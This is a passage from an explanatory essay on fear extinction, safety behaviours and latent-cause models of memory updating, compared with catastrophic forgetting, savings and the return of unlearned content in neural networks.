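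If the person only partly trusts the button, the rule predicts partial extinction. Suppose the button has a strength of −0.50. The cue and the button then add up to 0.33, so the missing shock is a mild surprise, and both strengths fall until they add up to zero. The cue ends at about 0.67, which is below its starting value of 0.83 but far above the 0 it would approach in extinction without the button. *Do safety behaviors preserve threat expectancy?* compared a behaviour that ruled out the unpleasant event with one that only made it milder. In both experiments, the behaviour that ruled it out prevented extinction.

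Partial protection may also explain why *A dimensional measure of safety behavior* found no difference between groups in protection from extinction. Participants could choose how much to avoid. The researchers suggest that some never stopped avoiding completely, so even those who were meant to learn that the cue was safe could have attributed their safety partly to their own behaviour. The test also took place in a different context from extinction, so renewal may have raised fear in everyone.

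An easy avoidance response can return even after the fear has faded. In *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans*, volunteers who could no longer click a button to cancel a shock became afraid again, but the fear extinguished over the following trials. When the button became available again, many resumed clicking it, although they had just seen that they didn't need to. When they lost the button a second time, they again rated the cue as more dangerous.

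Avoidance can even create fear where there was little reason for it. In *Safety behaviors toward innocuous stimuli can maintain or increase threat beliefs*, van Dis, Krypotos and colleagues (2022) found that taking precautions against a harmless cue could make people believe more strongly that it was dangerous. The participants probably credited the precaution when nothing bad happened.

Punishing avoidance does not reliably stop it. When Solomon's team put the shock on the far side of the barrier, so that the dogs jumped into it, many jumped even more. Solomon's 1964 review reports that avoidance commonly increases at first when the punishment is the same unpleasant event the animal learned to escape. Carlsmith trained some rats to run from shock, then punished their running with a loud horn. Other rats learned to run from the horn and were punished with shock. Both groups stopped running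 sooner than rats punished with the same event they had been trained to escape. A familiar shock presumably makes the animal think the place is still dangerous, so it runs, as it has learned to do.

Staying away is even harder to correct than running away, because there is no action for an observer to block. Solomon mentions preliminary observations of puppies that had been swatted with a newspaper for eating horsemeat and rewarded for eating pellets. When the puppies were offered only horsemeat, they starved to death.

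### Safety behaviours in exposure therapy

Many anxious patients face what they fear but take precautions. A man with panic attacks, for example, might carry a tranquilliser to the supermarket and, when nothing bad happens, credit the tranquilliser. Therapists call such precautions safety behaviours, and many try to remove them from exposure therapy. Patients who use them tend to do worse, but this is weak evidence on its own, since the most frightened patients probably take the most precautions. Several studies have also found that treatment works better without them.

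Other researchers think a strict ban on safety behaviour is unnecessary. Milosevic and Radomsky (2013), in *Keep Your Eye on the Target*, found that threat beliefs can weaken even when people use it. In one such experiment, people afraid of spiders tested a specific belief about them during a short session with a live tarantula, some with protective gear and some without. The belief weakened substantially and by about the same amount in both groups. Allowing precautions may also persuade people to begin a treatment they would otherwise refuse.

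Both sides can be right, because the effect of a precaution depends on what the patient thinks it prevents. Suppose a woman wearing thick gloves believes that a tarantula will leap at her face as soon as she comes near. The gloves would not stop it from leaping, so if it sits still, she has evidence against her belief. If she instead believes that its bite will kill her, she can attribute her survival to the gloves. A therapist can therefore ask what the patient expects to happen and whether the precaution would explain why it didn't. This seems more useful than a general rule for or against safety behaviours, but an easy precaution may still come back later, as the button clicks did.

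It also means that the age of a fear is a poor guide to its strength. A patient who has avoided lifts for twenty years may have a memory that would survive a hundred safe rides or one that would fade after five, and no one can tell which while the patient takes the stairs. To find out, someone has to prevent the avoidance and watch how quickly the fear declines. Solomon's team tried this by putting a sheet of glass above the barrier so that the dogs could not jump. Most of the dogs started jumping again once the glass was gone. The severe shocks may have left them with a fear too strong for a few safe trials to overcome, or they may have learned only that the box was safe when the glass was there.

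## A mathematical account of when old memories change

Solomon's dogs may have treated the box with the glass and the box without it as two situations, so they learned little about one from being safe in the other. Several mathematical models build on this idea. In these models, a learner that expects a shock and doesn't get one may conclude that the old situation continues but is less dangerous than it thought, in which case the old memory changes. If it instead concludes that the situation is new, it starts a second memory and leaves the first intact.

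Gershman and Niv (2010), in *Learning latent structure*, imagine a rat that hears 20 tones followed by shocks and then 20 tones followed by nothing. If the rat averaged over all 40, it would expect a shock half the time. Its predictions would be better if it recognised two procedures, and expected a shock almost certainly when the first seems to be back and none when the second seems to be continuing. The rat can't observe which procedure is running, so it has to infer it. Researchers call an unobserved situation of this kind a latent cause. Redish and colleagues had proposed a similar model in 2007, in which a learner creates a new state when events change sharply. The idea could also explain why rats whose hippocampus was damaged before training don't show renewal. Gershman and Niv suggest that these rats can't infer a second cause, so they attribute everything to one.

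### The equations

*The computational nature of memory modification* (Gershman, Monfils and colleagues, 2017) developed this into a model of when recalled memories change. Monfils's 2009 rat experiments had introduced extinction after a reminder.

On each trial, the learner starts from how plausible each cause was before the outcome. This is the prior:

prior for old cause k ∝ sum of 1 / (time since each earlier trial attributed to k)

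prior for a new cause ∝ α

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The learner divides each score by the total so that the scores add up to 1. The concentration, α (alpha), sets how readily the learner attributes a trial to a new cause. Each past trial attributed to an old cause adds to that cause's score, so the learner favors explanations with few causes. Recent trials add far more than distant ones, so the learner also expects the current situation to last.

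The likelihood is the probability of what happened if cause k was active. Each cause has its own association, w_k, which corresponds to V in the Rescorla-Wagner rule. The likelihood follows a bell curve centred on w_k, so an outcome far from what the cause predicts is improbable. With the published variance of 0.4, a missing shock is about 0.29 times as likely under a cause that fully predicts a shock as under one that predicts none. A second bell curve gives the probability of the cue and matters little when the cue stays the same.

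Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, q_k, which is the probability that cause k was active given what happened:

q_k = (prior for k × likelihood under k) / (the same product, summed over all causes)

The learner then adjusts each association:

change in w_k = η × q_k × (r − w_k)

η (eta) is the learning rate, and r is the outcome, 1 for a shock and 0 for none. This is the Rescorla-Wagner rule with q_k added, so each memory changes in proportion to the probability that its cause was active. If α is 0, there can only ever be one cause, and the model becomes the Rescorla-Wagner rule.

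Fear on the next trial depends on the average of all the w_k, each weighted by how probable its cause is at that moment. Fear can therefore return when these probabilities shift, even if no association has changed.

### A worked illustration

This example uses invented numbers. A rat has had ten pairings of tone and shock and attributes them all to one cause. If we ignore time at first, so that each pairing counts as 1, and set α to 0.5, the prior odds of a new cause are 0.5 to 10.

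Now the tone comes without a shock. Suppose "no shock" has a probability of 0.05 under the old cause and 0.5 under a new one, because the rat knows nothing about the new one. The new cause scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the old one scores 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. The posterior probability of a new cause is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.5), or about 0.33.

If the experimenter had first made the shocks less frequent, the old cause might give "no shock" a probability of 0.3. It would then score 10 × 0.3 = 3, and the new cause's posterior probability would be 0.25 / 3.25, or 0.08. The old memory would get 92% of the learning instead of 67%.

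A larger share does not immediately produce a larger change, because tapering also makes the missing shock less surprising. With a learning rate of 0.3, the old association falls by 0.19 in both cases. The difference appears over the following trials and depends on time. In the published simulations, a day is 20 time units and α is 0.1. Ten pairings, spaced one unit apart and ending a day earlier, then score a total of only 0.41 instead of 10. The table shows the probability that the old cause is still active.

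| Trial | Shocks end abruptly | Shocks taper off |
|---|---|---|
| First harmless trial, ignoring time | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| First harmless trial, a day after the pairings | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Next harmless trial, one unit later | 0.07 | 0.93 |

When the shocks end abruptly, a new cause is the more probable explanation for the first trial. Because that cause was just active, it is much more probable than the old one on the second trial, and the old memory stops changing almost at once. After tapering, the old cause is more probable on the first trial and remains so, which means nearly all the learning weakens the original fear. The best extinction procedure would therefore keep the prediction error large enough to cause learning but small enough that the learner doesn't infer a new cause.

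### Recovery, drugs and reminders

The model predicts spontaneous recovery because it divides each trial's weight by the trial's age. Suppose extinction took place a day after the pairings. One day later, an extinction trial is 20 units old and a pairing is 40, so the extinction trial counts twice as much. 200 units after extinction, the model's equivalent of a month, it counts only 1.1 times as much. The two causes are then almost equally plausible, so about half of the old association affects behaviour again. The model also predicts that recovery is never complete, because the extinction cause is always more recent. But recovery in Bouton's laboratory was sometimes complete, and Gershman and colleagues acknowledge that the model can't explain this.

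In the model, a drug that blocks reconsolidation multiplies each association by (1 − q_k), where q_k is the probability the learner assigns to cause k. After one brief reminder, the old cause is the most probable, so the drug damages the fear memory. After many harmless trials, the extinction cause is the most probable, so the drug damages the safety memory instead. An old memory resists the drug because its cause has a low prior, and a strong one resists because the missing shock is so surprising that the learner infers a new cause. The best argument for the model is that the same equations, with the same settings, produce all of these boundary conditions.

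The equations so far don't explain the reminder effect, because a reminder is just a harmless trial and they give no reason why a pause after it should matter. Gershman and colleagues suppose that the animal "ruminates" during the pause, repeating the calculation of q_k and w_k up to three times. The first pass lowers the old association a little, which makes the missing shock less surprising under the old cause. That raises the probability of the old cause, so the second pass lowers the association further. By the time extinction begins, the old cause predicts "no shock" well enough for the animal to attribute the harmless trials to it. After a very long pause, the prior again favours a new cause. Rumination is a possible answer to the question that the reviewers of Ni and colleagues raised about the ten-minute pause. If it is correct, keeping the animal busy during the pause should abolish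 the effect.

The simulations' timing fits the experiments poorly, though. In the simulations, a pause of 3 units works and a pause of 100 is too long. At 20 units a day, those are 3.6 hours and five days. In the experiments, the pauses that worked lasted ten minutes to an hour, and the pause that was too long lasted six hours. Gershman and colleagues describe the units as arbitrary and only roughly matched to real time, but time is central to their explanation.

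### Gradual extinction

The same researchers had already tested whether tapering protects against the return of fear, in *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* (Gershman, Jones and colleagues, 2013). In two experiments, they gave rats three pairings of a tone and a shock, then 24 more tones the next day. One group got no more shocks. A "gradual" group got five, spaced further and further apart, and a "reverse" group got five, spaced closer and closer together. No rats got a shock during the last nine tones. The table gives the percentage of the tone that the rats spent freezing.

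| Group | Trials with a shock | End of extinction | 30 days later | End of extinction | After two extra shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 24 | 28 | 13 | 54 |
| Gradual | 1, 3, 6, 10, 15 | 30 | 22 | 26 | 32 |
| Reverse | 1, 6, 10, 13, 15 | 27 | 34 | 23 | 56 |

The first two freezing columns come from 47 rats tested for spontaneous recovery, and the next two from 32 other rats tested for reinstatement. The reverse group is a clever control because it received as many shocks as the gradual group, with different timing on only two trials. Any difference between these groups must come from the order of the shocks.

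The reinstatement result is the stronger of the two. In the other experiment, the standard group's fear rose by only four points in 30 days, which leaves little recovery for tapering to prevent. When the researchers tested the rats one day after extinction, the gradual group froze more than the standard group. The original paper reported that the change in freezing since the end of extinction did not differ between groups. In *Corrigendum*, Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2021) removed a rat they had included by mistake and found that the change did differ. Freezing had risen in both groups that got shocks during extinction. The gradual group was more afraid than the standard group after a day but less afraid after a month, which the theory doesn't obviously predict.

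Kennedy, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain*, made the shocks weaker instead of rarer. Their rats learned with shocks of 0.8 milliamps. For the gradual group, the shocks fell to 0.4 milliamps the next day, then to 0.2 and 0.1, before several sessions with the tone alone. Across six experiments, 46 rats given this treatment and 47 given standard extinction froze about equally at the end of extinction, but the gradual group showed clearly less spontaneous recovery two or three weeks later.

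Two controls helped rule out simpler explanations. Rats that got the same weaker shocks in a scrambled order showed as much fear after reinstatement as rats that had standard extinction. Rats that went straight to 0.1 milliamps for one or three days also showed no benefit. But the individual experiments had only eight rats per group, and their results were less consistent than the pooled result. In two of them the benefit appeared after reinstatement but not in spontaneous recovery, and a third showed the reverse.

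The finding about 0.1-milliamp shocks conflicts with that of Popik and colleagues, whose rats lost their fear after going straight from 0.5 to 0.1 milliamps. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that the drop from 0.8 to 0.1 in their own experiment was big enough for the rats to infer a new situation. But Popik and colleagues also succeeded when the original shocks were twice as strong, an even bigger drop, so something else about the procedures must differ.

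In other experiments by Kennedy and colleagues, when gradual extinction took place in a different box from the original learning, or began three weeks after it, the rats later showed more fear than those given standard extinction. The general theory can explain this, since a new place or a long delay is itself a reason to infer a new cause. But patients' fears are usually old and acquired outside a therapist's office, so gradual extinction might make them worse.

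There is little evidence from people. In one experiment, gradual extinction reduced the return of the startle response but had no effect on skin conductance or stated expectancy. The general principle has some support outside fear research. In *Statistical Computations Underlying the Dynamics of Memory Updating* (Gershman, Radulescu and colleagues, 2014), people watched a line change in length and angle, then reconstructed one of the first lines from memory. They were more accurate if the sequence had included an abrupt jump than if it had changed gradually throughout. The jump seems to have led them to store the later lines separately, so these interfered less with memory of the earlier ones.

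### Fitting the model to data

The latent-cause theory inspired the gradual-extinction experiments, but the original model could not reproduce their results, in particular the difference between the gradual and reverse groups. If a learner estimates a cause's danger by counting how often a shock followed, five shocks in 24 trials give the same estimate in any order.

Song, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the effectiveness of fear extinction through latent-cause inference*, fixed this with a version of the model that makes four main assumptions. First, the rat gives less weight to older trials when it judges which cause is active. Second, it gives more weight to recent outcomes when it judges how dangerous a cause is. Third, between sessions it keeps only the most probable explanation of what has happened so far. Fourth, on any trial it has a 70% chance of repeating what it did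 on the trial before. With these assumptions, the model assigns every trial in the gradual group to one cause. In the reverse group, it assigns all the trials with shocks to one cause and all those without to another.

Song and colleagues say that they tailored the model to the data. When they removed any one of its four assumptions, the simulation no longer matched the pattern. They take this as evidence that each assumption is necessary, but a model that needed four additions to fit one set of results would be expected to fail without any one of them. The model has nine adjustable settings, which they refined by searching for the best match, while the main results to explain were six group averages. Even then, it predicted no overall rise in fear in the reverse group, although the rats' fear rose. It also predicted that freezing would fall in all three groups on the day after extinction,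 but it rose in two. To reproduce a separate finding, that extinction works better when spread over several sessions, Song and colleagues had to cut α to a quarter of its usual value.

These simulations describe group averages, because individual rats' behaviour during extinction varied too much for Song and colleagues to fit each one. In *Misclassification in memory modification in AppNL-G-F knock-in mouse model of Alzheimer's disease*, Huang, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) fitted the 2017 model to individual mice, some healthy and some with mutations that produce the brain plaques of Alzheimer's disease. Each mouse went through fear learning, extinction and a single unexpected shock. Afterwards, the healthy mice froze about as much as they had before extinction, while the mutant mice froze less. The fits linked this difference to a lower α in the mutant mice. For the older mutant mice, the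 model also tolerated less variation in the cue, so it treated the tone after the extra shock as something new.

These estimates are uncertain because the model had about ten settings for each mouse and only 36 trials to estimate them from. Huang and colleagues warn that other values might fit equally well. The typical values of α were between 1 and 2.4, at least ten times the 0.1 that Gershman and colleagues used. When Huang and colleagues fitted the typical behaviour of healthy six-month-old mice, the model inferred two causes during the original learning and no new ones during extinction. Extinction weakened the associations of both causes, one less than the other. For healthy twelve-month-old mice, the model did infer new causes during extinction. The same equations can therefore describe extinction mainly as unlearning or as new learning, depending on the settings.

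### Rival models

*A Neurally Constrained Computational Model of Context-Dependent Fear Extinction Recall and Relapse* (Rajagopal and Polk, 2024) bases its model, ConFER, on the brain's fear circuit instead of on statistics. In ConFER, the cue connects directly to two groups of cells in the amygdala, one for threats and one for rewards. The context reaches the same cells through the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex. A shock strengthens the links from both cue and context to the threat cells, and the cue's link grows faster. Extinction leaves these links unchanged and strengthens only the context's link to a few randomly recruited reward cells. The balance between the two groups determines how afraid the animal is.

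Links from the context fade with time, but links from the cue don't. This difference produces spontaneous recovery because the safety memory depends entirely on the context, while the fear depends mostly on the cue. Renewal occurs because a new room has no links to the reward cells. After learning in one room and extinction in another, ConFER predicts that fear will return fully in the first room, slightly less in a third, and almost not at all in the room where extinction took place. This matches the results from rats. The model also predicts nearly complete spontaneous recovery after 21 days, but Rajagopal and Polk set the rate of fading to produce this result.

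They also make a new prediction about counterconditioning, in which a reward follows the cue. In their simulation, the cue itself gained a lasting link to the reward cells, and less than half as much fear returned after 21 days as after extinction. The human studies that Anderson and colleagues reviewed are split on whether less fear returns after counterconditioning than after extinction.

ConFER and the latent-cause model differ on whether extinction can ever change the original fear. In ConFER, harmless trials never weaken the link between cue and threat, and every shock strengthens it. In its current form, ConFER therefore cannot explain why a few well-spaced shocks during extinction would leave rats less afraid later. The gradual-extinction results are evidence against it, although it explains renewal much more simply than the latent-cause model does.

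Cochran and Cisler (2019), in *A flexible and generalizable model of online latent-state learning*, keep the idea of hidden situations but change how the learner infers them. Their learner keeps a running score of how badly the situations it already knows explain events, and adds a new one when the score passes a threshold. Over time, it drifts back towards treating each known situation as equally likely to be active, which produces spontaneous recovery. The learner also needs to remember much less, because it doesn't consult its earlier trials. But only surprising outcomes can lead it to add a new situation. A change of room or a long delay just makes it less sure which known situation it is in. The model therefore predicted that gradual extinction would still work in a different box or after three weeks, and the experiments by Kennedy and colleagues contradicted this prediction.

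An older model by Osan and colleagues represents memories as stable patterns in a network of simulated nerve cells. A small mismatch between the recalled pattern and current events changes that pattern, while a large mismatch creates a new one. The model reproduces several of the boundary conditions. But because it does not represent time, it predicts that the length of the pause after a reminder makes no difference, which Gershman and colleagues count as a failure.

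### If the reminder effect is not real

The failed replication in Leuven casts doubt on that judgement. For people, the model of Osan and colleagues may have been right about the pause.

Gershman and colleagues knew of several failures to repeat the reminder effect when they published their model in 2017, and they simulated two of them. In one, the memory was 29 days old, and in the other, extinction took place in a different room. Both conditions make a new cause more likely, so the model predicts that the reminder will fail. But neither explanation fits the Leuven experiment, which followed the original schedule with a day between sessions.

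The model would still hold without the reminder effect, because rumination is a separate part. If the learner makes only one pass after every trial, the model still explains spontaneous recovery, gradual extinction and the drug experiments. But because it can produce the reminder effect with three passes and remove it with one, matching the effect adds little support for the theory, even though explaining it was one of the main aims of the 2017 paper. The researchers chose a limit of three passes because it matched the data best. They also fitted two further settings, which control how expectation turns into fear, separately to the reminder experiments.

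The human experiments pose another problem. In both the original study and the replication, a shock followed the danger square only 38% of the time. In the illustration above, "no shock" would then have a probability of 0.62 under the old cause, compared with 0.5 under a new one. People should therefore attribute the harmless trials to the old cause and unlearn the fear, with or without a reminder. Gershman and colleagues predicted in 2013 that occasional shocks during learning should reduce both spontaneous recovery and reinstatement. But in Leuven, fear returned overnight in people who had no reminder.

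This does not refute the model, since people could still infer from a long run of harmless trials that something has changed, and more fear might have returned if every square had come with a shock. An experiment could compare pairing every square with a shock to pairing only some. If fear returned just as strongly in both cases, that would count against the theory, whether or not reminders work.

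## Forgetting and fast relearning in neural networks

Bouton could only infer from behaviour what his rats still remembered. Researchers can examine an artificial neural network more directly, by reading every weight and running different tests on identical copies. But a single weight means little by itself, and a network that no longer gives a learned response may still retain much of what it learned. Researchers therefore often do what Bouton did, making a response disappear and then testing what brings it back and how quickly.

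### How new training overwrites old

A network that trains on one task and then on another often abruptly forgets the first, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. It happens because the two tasks share weights. Suppose a tiny network has one weight each for "square", "blue" and "yellow", and predicts a shock by adding the weights of whatever it sees. Training on blue squares with shocks brings "square" and "blue" to 0.5 each, so the network predicts 1 for blue squares. It then trains only on yellow squares, which are safe. At first it predicts 0.5 for them, because they are squares too. Gradient descent corrects this by lowering both active weights equally, to 0.25 for "square" and −0.25 for "yellow". The network now predicts 0 for yellow squares, but its prediction for blue squares has also fallen, to 0.75, even though it saw no blue squares in the second round of training.

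The damage can be far worse in a large network. Mixing old examples with new ones prevents it, because the weights then have to fit both, but this requires keeping the old examples.

Losing the blue square this way is different from learning that it has become safe. In *Forgetting Is Everywhere*, Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) define forgetting as the loss of information a learner had already gained, excluding justified changes of belief. They prove that a learner that applies Bayes' rule exactly can adapt without forgetting in this sense. Gradient descent has no such guarantee, because it lowers whichever weights contributed to the error, whether the old lesson has become false or merely shares weights with a new one.

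### Elastic weight consolidation

An influential early remedy came from Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They took the idea from evidence that the brain makes some connections harder to change once a skill depends on them. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty to the error that training tries to reduce:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ (λ/2) × F_i × (θ_i − θ*_i)²

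L_B is the error on the new task, B. θ_i is the current value of weight i, and θ*_i is the value it had at the end of the old task, A. F_i estimates how much weight i matters to task A, based on how sharply the error on A would rise if the weight moved. The sum runs over all the weights, and λ sets how much the old task counts overall. This λ is unrelated to the one in the Rescorla-Wagner rule. The penalty acts like a spring on each weight, pulling it back toward its old value, and the spring is stiffer for weights that matter more to A.

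In the tiny network, the "square" and "blue" weights have stiff springs, and the "yellow" weight has none because task A never used it. Training can therefore lower "yellow" to −0.5 without penalty and leave the other two at 0.5. The network then predicts 0 for the yellow square and still predicts 1 for the blue square.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, scrambling the pixels in a different fixed way for each task. With ordinary training, the network lost the earlier tasks. When changes to every weight were penalized equally, it kept the first task but could not learn the second properly. With elastic weight consolidation, it learned a long series of tasks and its error rate rose only modestly. They also trained agents on sets of ten Atari games, where a total score of 10 meant human level or better on all of them. Agents with ordinary training never scored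 above 1, because they lost each game as they learned the next, while agents with the penalty learned several games. In a replication with the same title, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) confirmed that the method greatly reduces forgetting but slightly slows the learning of new tasks.

The penalty also protects outdated lessons. Suppose shocks stop following the blue square. The error now pulls the prediction towards 0, while the springs pull "square" and "blue" back to 0.5 each. If λ is 2, F is 1 for both weights and the error is half the squared difference, the forces balance when each weight is 0.25. The prediction then stays at 0.5 however long the harmless trials continue. F_i measures only how much a weight mattered to the old task, not whether that task still exists. An engineer could remove the penalty for an outdated task, but would first have to know that the task was outdated.

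### Relearning what seems lost

In 1885, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus reported that he could relearn forgotten lists faster than he had first learned them. This advantage is called savings, and its counterpart in conditioning is rapid reacquisition. Neural networks can also show savings.

In *Stimulus-to-stimulus learning in RNNs with cortical inductive biases*, Vafidis and Rangel (2024) trained a simulated network of brain cells to respond to a cue as it would to the outcome that followed. They then presented the cue alone until the network's expectation of the outcome had almost vanished. When they paired the cue with the outcome again, the network relearned the link faster than it learned to link the cue to a new outcome. This happened because the cells' responses to the cue had not fallen all the way to zero, although the expectation calculated from them nearly had. Vafidis and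 Rangel acknowledge that the network shows no spontaneous recovery. They also write that their form of extinction does not allow faster relearning, which contradicts their own result.

Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, found savings after a much more thorough loss. Their interest was in children adopted from abroad, who can lose their first language completely and yet relearn its sounds unusually fast. They trained speech-recognition models on one language, such as German, and then switched them abruptly to another, such as French. Within 4,000 updates, accuracy at predicting the next piece of a German word had fallen to 25.9%, close to the 25.4% measured when the part of the model that writes out the words received no usable sound. In French, the models eventually did as well as models trained only on French (93.6% against 93.7%).

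When trained on German again, these models reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had trained only on French. Models that had started with English instead of German are a better comparison, because they had also lost a first language. The German-first models needed 12.8% fewer steps than these, so most of the advantage came from having learned German before.

The trace of German was mostly in the first four of the twelve layers that process sound. When the researchers swapped these layers with those of a French-only model, the advantage shrank more than when they swapped later ones. The model had therefore probably kept some of its early processing of German sounds but lost most of what it had built on top of that. Plantinga and colleagues expect weaker traces of higher-level knowledge such as grammar. A habit like asking before deleting files may also depend on later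 layers, so this experiment gives little reason to expect that such a habit would leave a similar trace.

Individual facts can also leave traces, at least when the forgetting is incomplete. In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, Zhou (2026) taught invented facts to copies of a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. For each fact, one copy learned the right answer, another saw the same names and answers without the link between them, and a third learned a wrong answer. All the copies then trained on the same stream of new facts.

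During the first 16 updates of relearning, the odds of the right answer grew on average about 19% more in the copy that had once known it than in the copy that had seen only the names. The copy with the wrong answer had no such advantage, so familiarity with the question doesn't explain the result. Relearning took about 18% fewer updates than learning facts the model had never seen.

The copy that had learned the answer was still slightly biased towards it when relearning began. Its advantage in relearning remained after a statistical adjustment for this bias, but an adjustment is weaker evidence than a test after complete forgetting. Zhou achieved complete forgetting only by damaging the model so badly that the comparison was meaningless.

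### Forgetting that reverses itself

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, found that training on new facts can hide old ones and later bring them back. They taught a network the home towns, employers and other details of two groups of invented people, A and B. Each group's answers came from a different half of the possible answers, so the towns in group A's facts, for example, never appeared in group B's. They then trained the network on new people only.

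When the new people's answers came from both halves, the network slowly forgot both groups. When the new answers came only from B's half, recall of group A collapsed before the network had learned the new facts. Recall then partly recovered, although no fact about group A reappeared in training, and finally declined slowly.

The explanation starts from what the facts have in common. Every question about a home town has a similar form, so an update for one person also affects the others. Each fact has a representation, the pattern of activity from which the network reads the answer. Early in training, the representation of every old fact moves at roughly the same rate:

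rate of movement ≈ −α × average error on the new facts

Here α is the degree to which the facts share a form. If all the new answers lie in one half, the errors all push every representation towards that half. The network then answers a question about someone in group A with a town from B's half. Even at the worst point, a simplified version of the network still ranked the right answer first in its own half for most of the hidden facts.

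The recovery depends on normalisation, a standard component that keeps each representation at a fixed overall size. As the shared shift grows, the part that distinguishes one person from another shrinks. The network eventually needs that part for the new people too, so training reverses the shift and the old facts become readable again. The slow decline comes from small changes specific to each fact, which keep accumulating. Subtracting the shared shift removed the collapse and left only the slow decline.

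They also tested OLMo 2 1B, an openly available language model, on real facts it already knew. Its recall of those facts collapsed and then recovered when it learned about invented people with random details, but did not recover when it learned which companies make certain real products. Palit and colleagues think this is because the kind of product is a clue to the kind of company, so the shared shift remains useful and training never reverses it. When they removed the single largest direction of change from each set of weights, most of the old facts returned in this case too. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. This is strong evidence that the facts were still there, but it comes from one pretrained model, and the invented people and real products also differed in other ways.

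Unlike researchers who study extinction in animals, Palit and colleagues could separate suppression from real weakening, and they found both.

### Unlearned content that returns

Machine unlearning tries to make a trained model forget particular content, such as private information or copyrighted text, so that the model behaves as if it had never been trained on it. Later training on harmless data can bring the content back. Researchers had mostly attributed this to the new data being about the same topic.

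Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, compared the effects of topic and sentence structure on relearning. They took a language model that had learned 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors and made it unlearn ten of the authors. They then trained it further on one of two harmless sets. The first contained questions about the same ten authors, but none that asked for their names. The second contained questions that asked for the names of different authors, in the same form as the unlearned questions ("What is the full name of the author born in…"). On a scale from 0 to 1, the first set's wording scored 0.23 for similarity to the unlearned questions, and the second set's scored 0.45.

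The second set consistently brought back more of the unlearned names. In one comparison, after 50 steps of unlearning, the same-topic questions revived no names, while the similarly worded ones revived them within a few updates. Unlearning had mainly suppressed the standard phrasing, "The full name of the author is", and had less effect on the name that came after it, so the model produced the name again once harmless examples restored the phrasing.

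This resembles reinstatement, because the model receives something closely related to the original lesson, but not the lesson itself. It also resembles renewal, if the wording of a question counts as its context.

Yoon and colleagues propose rephrasing the questions in many ways before unlearning them. After 50 steps, the similarly worded questions no longer revived the names, and the model also kept more of its knowledge about the other 190 authors. Extinction in several contexts relies on the same idea, but it did not stop fear from recovering in the human experiment that Anderson and colleagues describe. The method may work better on a model because researchers can see which words the unlearning has missed. The result covers only one kind of question about fictitious people, so other content might still return in another way. Training a model to refuse a question is even easier to undo,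 because it only hides the answer.

### Where the comparison with animals fails

Spontaneous recovery has no real counterpart in ordinary weights. Pavlov's dog salivated more after 23 minutes in which nothing happened. A stored network will give the same output for the same input and settings no matter how long it is stored, because its weights do not change. Group A's facts did return by themselves in a way, but only because training continued, and the number of hours it took was irrelevant.

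Reconsolidation is an even poorer match for neural networks. Answering a question does not make a language model's weights changeable, so there is no period afterwards in which a drug, or anything like one, could interfere. During training, the network produces an answer and adjusts its weights in the same step. A reminder followed by a ten-minute pause would have no effect, because the weights do not change during the pause.

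One exception is Titans, an earlier design described in *Tell Me What To Learn* (2026), in which a separate memory module changes its own weights during use in response to surprising input. This is closer to the idea that a prediction error opens a memory to change. However, the module changes as it processes text, so an idle hour still makes no difference.

The clearest counterpart to renewal occurs within the text a model is currently working with. In *Attention as Conditioning*, Qiao (2025) ran conditioning tests on small networks that use attention, the mechanism language models use to draw on earlier parts of a text. Standard attention keeps every earlier item and retrieves the ones that best match the current input. One alternative, DeltaNet, compresses all the items into a single table and updates it with a formula that matches the Rescorla-Wagner rule term for term.

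When a cue acquired a new outcome, only 6.5% of the original association survived in DeltaNet, compared with 67.6% under standard attention. Standard attention also showed strong renewal. After learning in one context and extinction in another, the response rose by 39% to 44% on return to the first. Spontaneous recovery was almost absent in every network. Theories of extinction disagree about whether the original association is overwritten or kept alongside the new one, and these designs differ in the same way. But these associations last only as long as the text does, and Qiao's results don't show what happens to lessons in trained weights.

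### Networks that infer the situation

If overwriting comes from using the same weights for everything, a network could avoid it by identifying its current situation and changing only the memory for that situation. Kirkpatrick and colleagues' Atari agent did a version of this, keeping a separate model of each game and adding a new model when it explained recent events better than the existing ones. Telling the agent which game it was playing helped only modestly. *Reconciling Shared versus Context-Specific Information in a Neural Network Model* (2023) gave each inferred latent cause its own marker within a single network, so the network didn't have to grow with every new cause. *Separating the what and how of compositional computation to enable reuse* (2025) paired a system that infers the context with a second network whose active connections depend on that context.

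*SPIRE* (Jia, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent example, a controller for simulated bodies. It has six memory slots, and each slot in use predicts what the controller's actions will lead to. While the active slot predicts well, the controller keeps using and updating it. If the predictions go wrong for some time, it pauses learning and makes up to 24 small test movements. It compares the results with those stored for each known situation, then stays with the current slot, returns to an older one or starts a new one. Unlike the latent-cause model, which can spread a change over several memories, the controller changes only the slot it has chosen.

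The researchers trained the model on four tasks in a row and then on the first one again, without signalling when the task changed. After the first task returned, the model used its original slot for that task in 98.3% of steps. The table shows how much performance on the first task had dropped just after the return, averaged over eight runs. Negative numbers mean performance had improved.

| Method | Steering to a point | Three-joint arm | Resisting a hidden force |
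|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 8.5% | 9.2% | 6.4% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 9.2% | 14.0% | 3.1% |
| SPIRE | −1.8% | −3.4% | 3.5% |

SPIRE did better in two of the three settings. But this was a mild test of forgetting, since even the ordinary network lost less than a tenth of its performance and soon recovered it. The stored skills helped more clearly with learning a new task. The fourth task combined the first two, and SPIRE mastered it in 66 steps on average, compared with 109 for a controller with no experience. Resetting the skills from the first two tasks hurt its early performance, while resetting the skill from the unrelated third task made no difference.

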